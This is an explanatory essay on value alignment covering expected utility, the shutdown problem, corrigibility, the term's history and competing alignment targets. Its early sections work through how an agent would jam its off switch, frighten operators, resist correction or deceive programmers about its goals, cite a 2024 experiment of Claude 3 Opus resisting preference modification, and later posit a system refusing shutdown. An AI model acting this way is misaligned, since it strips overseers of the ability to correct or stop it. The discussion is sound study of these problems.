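# Value alignment: what the term means, and whether uncertainty about objectives makes AI safe

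## Objectives, goal-directed systems and the origin of the phrase

Value alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in line with what people want or value. Computer scientists have used the phrase since at least 2002, with different meanings. Some mean that a machine's objective should match a person's, others that a system should try to do what its user wants, and others that it should act morally. Much of the research grew out of the worry that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would have reason to stop its operators from switching it off. One proposed remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. Both the worry and the remedy rest on a small amount of decision theory.

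### Choosing by expected utility

An objective is whatever a system's choices aim to bring about. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected effect on some objective and adjusts when obstacles appear. For example, a chess program is goal-directed within the game if it looks for another checkmate when its opponent blocks the first. To calculate with objectives, theorists write them as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding five to each changes none of the system's choices.

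Suppose a robot has to bring a cup of coffee upstairs. Hot coffee has a utility of 10, lukewarm coffee 6 and no coffee 0. The lift is slow, so coffee taken that way always arrives lukewarm. The stairs are quick enough to keep the coffee hot, but if they are wet, the robot slips and spills it all. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the stairs being wet. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for the stairs and 6 for the lift, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the stairs.

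The 0.3 is a prior, a probability held before seeing some piece of evidence. Suppose the robot now detects a cleaner with a mop, and that a cleaner is there 80% of the time when the stairs are wet and 10% when they are dry. The probability of "wet, with cleaner" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and of "dry, with cleaner" 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that the stairs are wet is therefore now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77, which is called the posterior because it takes the evidence into account. The stairs are now worth only about 2.3, so the robot takes the lift. The evidence has changed its beliefs about the stairs but not its utility function.

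A reward function is something different, though people often confuse the two. It is the scoring rule that engineers use to train or define a reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns by trial and error which actions score well. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Engineers might give the coffee robot a point whenever a scale on the desk registers a full cup, but a cup of dishwater would earn the same point. So the reward function can differ from what its designers want, and the objective a system has after training can differ from both.

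### Why a wrong objective gives a reason to resist shutdown

For the robot at the lift, delivering the coffee is worth 6, but there is a 0.2 probability that a colleague nearby will switch it off before it arrives. If she does, the robot delivers no coffee and the outcome is worth 0, so carrying on has an expected value of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The robot could first jam its own switch. That would take a minute and let the coffee cool a little more, reducing the value of the outcome to 5.5 but making delivery certain. Since 5.5 is more than 4.8, the robot jams the switch.

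This sum includes neither a wish to survive nor the colleague's reasons. She may have noticed that the cup contains cleaning fluid, but that possibility doesn't affect the choice unless the designers gave it a number. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the point about survival as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, likewise observed that even a goal like bringing the user coffee implies avoiding shutdown. Stephen Omohundro had argued more generally in 2008 that intelligent systems with almost any goal will tend to preserve their own existence. In an essay for OpenMind, Russell treated this as the most relevant argument that a wrongly specified purpose has no easy solution.

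The same reasoning applies to attempts to correct an agent's objective. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an agent that maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it another one, U\*. The agent uses U to compare futures, and a future in which it pursues U\* scores badly by U. It therefore has an incentive to prevent the correction, even though it understands that its programmers made a mistake. It may also have an incentive to deceive them about which function it has. Omohundro called the underlying tendency "goal-content integrity".

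An obvious reply is to give shutdown its own score, so that the agent loses nothing when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that a badly chosen score only replaces one bad incentive with another. Let *s* be the utility of shutting down on command. Carrying on is then worth 4.8 + 0.2*s*, and jamming the switch is still worth 5.5, so the robot jams the switch whenever *s* is below 3.5. Suppose the robot can also do something alarming that makes the colleague certain to press the button. That is worth *s*, which exceeds 4.8 + 0.2*s* when *s* is above 6, so a robot with a high shutdown score has reason to frighten people. Between 3.5 and 6 it does neither, but this range narrows if jamming the switch loses less utility, and if jamming loses none, only a score of exactly 6 removes both incentives. Even that balance does not last, because an agent's prospects change as it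 works, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A robot that has just spilled half the coffee expects less than 6 from delivering the rest, so it now prefers to be shut down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the resulting "shutdown problem" as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last condition matters because an agent that does nothing is easy to shut down.

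In a 2014 comment, Russell gave a reason to think that even a small error in a system's objective can matter. If the objective depends on only some of the variables the system can affect, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The coffee robot's objective covers temperature but leaves out noise, the carpet and anyone on the stairs. Such omissions do little harm in a weak machine. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that whether an imperfectly aligned agent is good enough to delegate to also depends on how accurate its beliefs are and on its "reach", the acts available to it. For example, a robot that cannot get at its off switch has the same incentive to disable it as one that can, but cannot act on that incentive.

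The argument applies only to systems that weigh actions by their expected effect on an objective, and whose available actions include some that affect the switch. Whether this condition holds is open to dispute. Nobody writes a utility function into a modern language model. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but compare the formal problem to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, and argue that someone who cannot solve the simple case will do worse with the real one. They also cite as confirmation a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted modification of its preferences. A commenter under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that such results have other explanations and that the actual faults of a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are mostly different ones. They disagree about whether training produces goal-directed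 systems in the relevant sense, and the arithmetic above cannot settle that.

### From Wiener's warning to "value alignment"

The concern behind value alignment is older than the term. In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener lectured on automation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* printed an adapted text the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He feared that people would understand what such machines were doing only when it was too late. The owner of a bottle factory automated for maximum output might go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games, if the rules for winning did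 not match what the country wanted, might win on points by sacrificing national survival. The second example describes what would now be called a wrong reward function. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Later writers tend to shorten this sentence when they quote it. Russell used it on a lecture slide with an ellipsis in place of Wiener's explanation of why we cannot interfere, which is that the action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene in time. The omission makes Wiener sound closer to Omohundro than he was. In this passage the machine is simply quicker than its owner and does not resist anybody. Wiener compares the situation to that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who does not know the spell that stops the broom.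 He came nearer to the later argument in his remarks on slavery, where he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But he did not explain, as Omohundro later did, why a machine's own purpose would give it a reason to keep people away from the switch.

The earliest datable use of "value alignment" in this sense appears to be the title of Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002), a technical report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They took their problem from economics, in which a principal, the person on whose behalf someone or something acts, has to delegate to an agent with "different value structures" and wants to give it incentives to serve the principal's aims. Their version was harder because the principal is a user and the agent is a piece of technology that can perceive and do only a few things,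 so the two do not describe the situation in the same terms. They claimed a constructive proof that one can always create the conditions necessary for trust between the two. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* counted only 18 citations of the paper and could not decide whether it had influenced Russell.

Russell himself used the phrase in November 2014, in the comment about neglected variables, which he wrote for a discussion on Edge.org. He wrote there that people would need to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems that work among humans. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reproduced the core of the comment on its site, including the statement that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". In another piece for Edge, Russell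 argued that domestic robots and self-driving cars will have to share a good deal of the human value system. He proposed that machines might learn it through inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from how they behave.

Meanwhile the word was spreading through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had until then spoken of "Friendly AI". Soares and Yudkowsky, both of MIRI, say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that their 2014 paper *Corrigibility* "introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'". Other records give this claim little support. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work on 18 October 2014, presented corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that drafts of the institute's research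 agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another contributor named that agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as the first MIRI paper to use the term, and added that earlier ones had mentioned alignment only in passing. The workshop version of *Corrigibility*, from January 2015, describes a system "aligned with its programmers' motivations", but uses "aligned" there as an ordinary adjective. Soares and Yudkowsky may be right about the exact three-word phrase, but "value alignment" is twelve years older than their paper.

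It is also unclear whether Russell named the problem. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value alignment problem* page credits him with the phrase, and Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it in public. But a contributor to the same thread reported asking Russell at an event and said he denied coining the name. The dates show at most that a phrase from 2002 reappeared in Russell's and MIRI's writing at nearly the same time, and that the two were in contact.

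The term then reached a wider readership. In January 2015 an open letter called for research on the social benefit of AI as well as on its capability. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, accompanied the letter and also appeared in *AI Magazine* that year. The paper cited MIRI's new agenda, which had "aligning" in its title. According to the commenter in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the shorter "AI alignment" took hold in 2018 with a newsletter and a research forum of that name, while Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the problem of control".

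### What the phrase left open

MIRI dropped the word "value" because, as Bensinger explained, it did not want people to equate the whole problem with teaching a machine values. He also found "value alignment" confusing, because it can suggest that people and machines both have values that must be brought together. A complaint from political science followed in *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Its contributor had asked AI researchers whose values they meant and usually heard "the user's values", which an economist would call preferences, whereas Russell had spoken of the whole human race. The term's meaning is still largely unsettled. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, found that use of the phrase "often lacks precision". Hu's *Value Alignment* (2026), from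 a Stanford course, offers four readings, on which an aligned system does what we intend, what we prefer, what is in our best interest, or what is morally right. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has drawn up a similar list. Because a system can satisfy one of these readings and fail another, the meaning of the term has to be settled first.

The second concerns the remedy. In a set of slides, under the heading "Value alignment", Russell proposed that a machine should start with a "broad Bayesian prior for human payoff". Such a machine has objective uncertainty, meaning that it has a probability distribution over what its objective is and can update it on evidence from people, just as the robot updated its estimate of the stairs when it saw the mop. Russell and his colleagues later developed the idea into assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows.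 The hope is that the machine will treat a person's attempt to switch it off as information about its objective, and allow it.

Soares and colleagues doubted this from the start. They imagined an agent that is uncertain about its utility function but built to maximise the "internal satisfaction" of all humans, and whose programmers trust that they can correct it by voicing their displeasure. That agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain only about what its designers left open, and their mistake was to fix internal satisfaction as the goal. The second question is whether uncertainty about objectives nonetheless makes a goal-directed system safer, and under what conditions.

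## What "value" stands for, and whose values count

The possible meanings of "value alignment" often coincide in practice, but they differ when the user is badly informed or when other people have something at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six targets that a system might be aligned with, and a single medical case shows how they differ.

### Six targets and one patient

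A patient with a bad knee takes warfarin, which slows clotting. Her daughter is getting married on Saturday, and she tells an AI medical assistant that can place pharmacy orders to get her as much ibuprofen as it can before then. She does not know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious stomach bleeding. Every month for a year, she has bought a packet and clicked past the warning. If somebody explained the danger, she would give up the monthly packet but accept the risk for one evening of dancing.

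| Target | An aligned agent does what... | What the assistant orders |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | its principal tells it to do | Every box the pharmacy will sell |
| Expressed intentions | its principal means it to do | Enough ibuprofen for a comfortable Saturday |
| Revealed preferences | its principal's behaviour shows that she prefers | The usual packet, every month |
| Informed preferences | its principal would want if she were rational and informed | One evening's dose |
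| Interests | is objectively best for its principal | Paracetamol, and an appointment about the knee |
| Moral values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Depends on the morality |

Hardly anyone wants a machine that follows instructions to the letter. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got what he asked for. In Gabriel's modern example, engineers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. The agent had a reward function rather than an instruction in words, but the mistake is similar, because in both cases someone specified a stand-in for what they wanted.

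An assistant that grasps the patient's intention understands that she wants a painless Saturday, not a garage full of tablets. Acting on that intention is close to intent alignment, which means trying to do what one's principal wants. It requires considerable knowledge of language and custom, since people leave most of what they mean unsaid. But the patient's intention rests on a mistake, and other people's intentions may be cruel. One could reply that she also intends to stay out of hospital, so an assistant that understood her would warn her. In that case expressed intentions overlap with informed preferences, and the boundary between them depends on how many of her background wishes count as part of the request.

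Economists use "revealed preference" to mean a preference shown by a person's choices. Machines can observe choices in real time, and inverse reinforcement learning relies on this evidence. There is little of it for emergencies, because people seldom face them. Gabriel's deeper objection is that nobody has explained why past choices should have authority over what a machine ought to do. The patient's choices reflect ignorance, and someone else's might reflect addiction. Many people also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how their neighbours should live. Preferences adapt to circumstances too. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone who has had little opportunity and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation, so a machine that serves her preferences will go on giving her little.

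Informed preferences correct for ignorance and poor reasoning, but nobody can observe them, so someone has to infer what the patient would want if she knew more, and may get it wrong. Information also doesn't change what a person ultimately cares about. David Hume thought that full information and sound reasoning were compatible with any goal, including harm to oneself or others. Kant and Derek Parfit disagreed, holding that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass. Gabriel considers that view too contested to build on.

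People disagree less about interests. Most accept that health, shelter, education, friendship and some control over one's life are good for a person. But the order of paracetamol in the table still rests on a judgement that a possible haemorrhage outweighs an evening's dancing, since friendship and control over one's life are also interests. Interests also leave out what people owe to one another. Stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible, and punishing an innocent person may even serve the interest of a whole society.

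Gabriel therefore prefers moral values as the target, because moral principles can combine the others. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do as they like unless they harm somebody else, so an assistant built on it would follow the patient's wishes and send the ibuprofen. An assistant whose morality forbids supplying a dangerous drug would refuse. If the pharmacy is running short, an assistant aligned with moral values should also consider the other customers. The other five targets would include those customers only by accident. Gabriel adds that in practice a machine can align only with people's beliefs about value, so its builders don't first have to settle whether moral facts exist.

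Warning the patient about the bleeding would remove much of the conflict in this case. She would then probably ask for one evening's dose, and her instruction, intention and informed preference would agree. They would still differ from her medical interest, even if she were given more information.

### "Value" as a placeholder

Yudkowsky avoids choosing among such targets. He uses "value" as a variable that each speaker fills in with whatever they want, or ought to want, from the eventual outcome of intelligent life that began on Earth, such as human flourishing or fun. The variable describes the outcome, and the machine's own goal may be quite different. For example, if a system merely carries out wishes after checking them with its user, and the results are good by human standards, its builders have solved the value alignment problem.

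"Value" could stand for what people would want in reflective equilibrium, the state in which further thought would no longer change their judgements. On this view, people should want what their present desires would become if they had more knowledge, more time to think and more self-control. Value might then be whatever a large majority would agree on at that point. Gabriel quotes Yudkowsky's 2004 formula, "coherent extrapolated volition", which covers what people would wish if they knew more, reasoned faster and were closer to being "the people we wished we were". Reflective equilibrium goes further than informed preferences, since reflection may change a person's goals as well as her beliefs. The patient might conclude that she had been vain about the dancing. But nobody can observe the end of such a process, and different people may reach different conclusions.

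The argument for using a placeholder is that much the same engineering problems arise whatever it stands for. The builders have to get the target into the machine, keep it there when the machine modifies itself, and recover if they described it badly. A few views don't fit this approach. On one, every sufficiently capable mind would discover the right goal for itself, so there would be nothing to align. On another, what matters is that AI systems pursue their own desires, so aligning them would be wrong.

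On LessWrong, one contributor objected to the phrase "human values" because it hides what speakers disagree about. Someone who says we should optimise for human values may mean their own preferences, other people's preferences after many hours of thought, or a moral obligation, and the contributor wanted them to say which. Another participant had defined human values as whatever human-like minds can want. The first contributor replied that such minds can want both chocolate cake and freedom from disease, and that the definition doesn't help weigh one against the other.

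The defence was that the vagueness is deliberate. Newcomers like to argue about which values a machine should have, because everyone has an opinion on that, and they neglect the harder problem, which is that nobody knows how to make a mind reliably pursue any goal. A third contributor accepted this as a strategy but doubted that readers would notice it, and suggested "alignment target" instead. That seems right. A placeholder does little harm among engineers who know that it is one, but when a company says its product is aligned with human values, customers will assume that somebody has decided which values those are.

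Few papers on value alignment explain what they mean by "value" or whose values count. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The exact figures are uncertain. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so preferences were bound to be prominent. Annotators also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although lopsided answers push kappa down. Still, the general finding fits the larger review by McKinlay and colleagues.

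### Learning values from what people do

The builders of the medical assistant might give up on definitions and let it learn from human behaviour. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this risks the "naturalistic fallacy", which is deriving what ought to be from what is. If few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is ethical. Purely factual premises cannot support a moral conclusion, so a machine that has only observed people has no grounds for any view about how it should act.

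Kim and colleagues call alignment by imitation "mimetic" and contrast it with "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to basic values such as honesty or fairness. Anchoring makes a machine honest, rather than only as honest as the average person. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the messages Twitter users sent it. When many of those were racist and misogynistic, Tay began to answer in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians did much better, but only because its designers had made a moral judgement in choosing considerate pedestrians for it to watch. Kim and colleagues remark that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

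Kim and colleagues accept that we could validly infer how machines ought to behave from facts about our values if we added the premise that machines ought to have our values. They reject that premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also do not want to have all the values they observe in others.

Their answer works better as an objection to copying conduct than to learning from considered opinion. A man who pads his expenses may sincerely believe that cheating is wrong, and a machine could learn his belief without copying his habit. But considered opinion can be wrong too. Kim and colleagues mention that a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Whoever trains a machine on human data has to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out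 sociopaths and fanatics, because this can't be determined from the data.

Anchors also need defending. Kim and Hooker favour one that tests whether a person's reasons for acting could still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Applying the test requires a fact about shops, which a machine could learn by observation, and a Kantian moral premise, which many utilitarians reject. The is-ought objection therefore shows that every design contains a moral premise, but it does not settle whether learning from people is a worse source of moral guidance than a philosopher's principle.

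### Whether preferences can represent values

According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026), most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that if they behave in line with people's preferences, they will also behave in line with people's values. The best-known criticism of this assumption is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a preference only ranks one option above another, and that people construct preferences from their reasons and values as needed. The patient's purchases show that she ranks ibuprofen above paracetamol, but not whether she does so because of the relief, the price or habit. Without knowing this, an assistant cannot predict what she will think of a new ointment.

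People cannot always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not regard them as equal. A utility function cannot represent this attitude, because it assigns each option a number. Unequal numbers would imply that she prefers one country. If both options instead have a value of 5, adding a small sum to her income in the richer country raises that option to 5.1, which implies that she should move. But she may be just as undecided as before.

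Defenders of preferences can answer that a rough summary is often good enough, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree where the task is narrow. People who buy groceries or plan a trip know how they weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can capture that. Problems arise when an assistant applies a score from one part of life to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that idealised preferences can deal with people who change their minds because they have learned something. It is harder to deal with someone who takes up a new way of life or grows used to an oppressive one. The later self may be no better informed than the earlier one, so a machine instructed to serve the person's informed preferences would still not know which self to serve. If it serves the person's current preferences, it may have an incentive to steer them towards preferences that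 are easier to satisfy.

Much of current practice depends less on preferences than its vocabulary suggests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the model towards answers that the program rates highly. The people comparing answers judge which one follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, and are rarely asked which they would like themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that these choices are evidence about a standard, and that engineers should treat the standard as the target.

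For a general-purpose system, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose as the standard an ideal of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what a person wants, does not pretend that hard choices are easy, and respects third parties. Such an assistant would tell the patient about the bleeding, offer paracetamol, and leave the decision about Saturday to her. Most readers would probably want this, but it rests on a moral view about how much control patients should have, which the critique of preferences does not establish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is.

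### Can the choice of target wait?

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical question, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to build in. The "simple thesis" is his name for the view that engineers can answer the technical question in a way that lets them load whatever values they like later. People who hold this view tend to conclude that the philosophy can wait. Yudkowsky's placeholder relies on a similar view, and Smart and colleagues found the same attitude in several influential papers. Leike and colleagues described their method as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback. Burns and colleagues told readers there was "No need to solve human values".

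Gabriel doubts the thesis because training methods favour some moralities over others. A reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward, which fits easily with act utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness. Rights are harder to express as rewards. If engineers want an agent never to lie and set a penalty of 100 for each lie, the agent will still tell any lie that gains it more than 100. If they make the penalty infinite, every action with any chance of a lie has an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing a careful action over a reckless one. Engineers can impose a rule as a separate constraint instead, but Gabriel notes that they must specify it completely in advance, and that agents trained this way tend to respect it only approximately.

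Another of his reasons is weaker now than it was in 2020. He thought that a Kantian machine would need to understand what a reason is, which was beyond most systems of the time. Language models now handle talk about reasons well enough for developers to train them on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, a model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. Developers who want different values can rewrite the principles. The model may not reliably act on the new text, but in this respect the simple thesis seems more plausible than it did.

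It looks worse in another respect. When many people provide the comparisons for human feedback, their disagreements have to be combined, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to how high each voter ranks an option. Suppose 100 raters judge whether the assistant should respond to the patient's order by supplying the drug, explaining the risk first, or refusing. Fifty-five prefer supplying to explaining and explaining to refusing. The other 45 like explaining best, then refusing, then supplying. With two points for a first place and one for a second, supplying gets 110 points, explaining 145 and refusing 45. Explaining wins, although a majority put supplying first.

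Without refusal in the comparisons, supplying beats explaining by 55 to 45, with one point for each first place. The earlier outcome therefore depended on an option that no rater liked best. This means an engineer who chooses which answers to show the raters makes part of the normative decision, perhaps without noticing.

The simple thesis is thus false of this method, though a weaker version holds. Some technical problems, such as keeping a goal stable while a system changes, look much the same for almost any target, and people can work on them without agreeing about morality. That doesn't mean the choice of target can wait, because until somebody chooses deliberately, the raters, the questions they are asked and the voting rule will determine the target by default. Gabriel still thinks that systems should be open to a wide range of values, but he thinks engineers have to design for that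 openness.

### One user, a developer or a society

So far the patient has been the only principal. But the company that runs the assistant may want to sell ibuprofen or may fear a lawsuit, and her insurer would rather not pay for a hospital stay. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is aligned only relative to some principal and to some degree, so the same system can be well aligned for one principal and misaligned for another. He therefore treats value alignment as a class of principal-agent problems, using a framework from economics that Shapiro and Shachter had applied to software in 2002.

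On LaCroix's account, misalignment has three sources, which he calls axes. The system's formal objective may differ from what the principal wants. The principal may lack information, as when the patient cannot tell whether the assistant recommends paracetamol for her safety or for a commission. There may also be several principals who want different things. Correcting one of these problems does not correct the others. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its purpose is to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which measure where the police have been. Neighbourhoods with many patrols produce many arrests, so the software sends more patrols there. The residents, who suffer most from the error, have the least opportunity to correct it.

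LaCroix's relativity usefully corrects talk of "the values of humanity". He points out that if the phrase means the specific preferences everybody shares, there are practically none, and if it means justice or welfare in general, it is too vague to guide a machine. But he stretches the word "principal" to cover everyone a system affects, as well as those who build, regulate or use it. A resident of a heavily policed street has delegated nothing to the software, and it does not act on her behalf, but she still has a moral claim against it about how it may treat her. Counting her as another principal makes her conflict with the police look like a disagreement between clients, and it gives no reason why her interest should ever prevail over theirs.

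He also writes that an AI agent has no values of its own because people program its objective function. That conclusion doesn't follow for systems that learn, because their objective after training may not match the function people programmed.

In practice, developers often decide by default whose values count. Smart and colleagues quote the team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which acknowledged aligning the model with the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Few other teams were as open. Only 29 of the 94 papers in the review gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

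Gabriel looks for fair ways of choosing principles, and discusses three, rather than trying to discover the true moral theory. He argues that even someone who had found that theory could not convince everybody else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different views about how to live, and building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on them. Spreading one's confidence over several theories does not help either, since other people will spread theirs differently.

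One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the most promising candidate, since defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all found grounds for them. They would stop the assistant from poisoning its user, but they give little guidance on how to treat a competent adult who asks for something dangerous. Duties to provide people with health care or education would offer more guidance, but there is less agreement on them. Published codes of AI ethics are no better. A survey of 84 such documents found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but the codes differed on what these words meant. Private companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America were poorly represented.

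Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing who they will be, so nobody can favour himself. Someone who might turn out to be the patient, the pharmacist or the company's owner would presumably want the assistant to be safe and to leave people some control. Gabriel suggests, more tentatively, that people behind the veil might also require advanced AI to benefit the worst-off most. But they would choose different rules for a personal assistant than for a system that runs a public service, and nobody yet knows which kinds of AI there will be.

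The remaining procedure is to add up what individuals want. Its best-known justification is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out. Suppose that every person and the machine maximise expected utility, that all hold the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

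U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + ... + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not fix the weights, and equal weights are less neutral than they sound because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose the patient assigns ibuprofen a utility of 10 and paracetamol 4, while her daughter, who dreads a night in the hospital, assigns them 0 and 8. With weights of one half each, ibuprofen scores 5 and paracetamol 6. But 20 and 8 represent the patient's preferences equally well, and with those numbers ibuprofen scores 10 and paracetamol 8. The decision changes even though neither person's preferences have. Using the formula therefore requires a normative judgement about how strongly the patient feels compared with her daughter, which the theorem does not provide.

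Voting avoids that comparison, but majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one mild requirement of reasonableness. Gabriel has more hope for people democratically discussing and endorsing high-level rules for AI than for continuously adding up their preferences. Such a public decision also has a legitimacy that a calculation lacks.

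Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reduce the problem by replacing the idea of one system that serves all of humanity with many systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on for that use. Patients, doctors and pharmacists might well agree on rules for dangerous orders, even if they could never agree about the good life. This will be easier for narrow systems than for general ones. LaCroix's "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment becomes harder as systems take on more tasks, enter more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has a precise objective that few people dispute. A general-purpose assistant may advise both the patient and her insurer, and the norms of a good assistant do not specify whose side it should take when the insurer asks about her.

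## What has to match for a system to count as aligned

Even if we agree that an AI medical assistant should serve the patient rather than her insurer, we still have to decide what must match her wishes. It could be what the assistant is built to maximise, what it is trying to do, how it behaves, or how things turn out for her. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things, and that researchers often disagree about which part of a system to align as well as which values to align it with.

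Three cases show the differences. A shopping assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but she prefers oranges. A landlord tells an obedient system to forge eviction notices and frighten his tenants into leaving, and it does so. A system with excellent moral judgement runs a famine relief programme and refuses its operators' order to shut down because it has correctly worked out that more people would die if it stopped that night.

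### The same objective function

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik and colleagues, 2018), from a group of researchers at Berkeley, describes value alignment as the problem of ensuring "that robot objectives are aligned with their end-users' objectives". A robot can meet this standard without copying the user's objective. If it watches someone in the morning, it can infer that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the person, and lets it learn what she finds rewarding.

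Their formal version is an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that only the person knows. In one example, the person needs paperclips and staples, and θ is the weight she puts on paperclips, so *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.6, 90 paperclips are worth 54 and 50 of each is worth 50. But a robot that estimates θ at 0.5 values 90 paperclips at 45, so it makes 50 of each.

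This robot has made the same kind of mistake as the shopping assistant, and it is unclear whether its objective matches the person's. Its payoff is defined to be the same as hers, but it acts on an estimate of that payoff, and the estimate is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe teaching and learning as ways of "achieving value alignment", which suggests that for them a robot becomes more aligned as its estimate improves. On that reading, the shopping assistant is not yet fully aligned.

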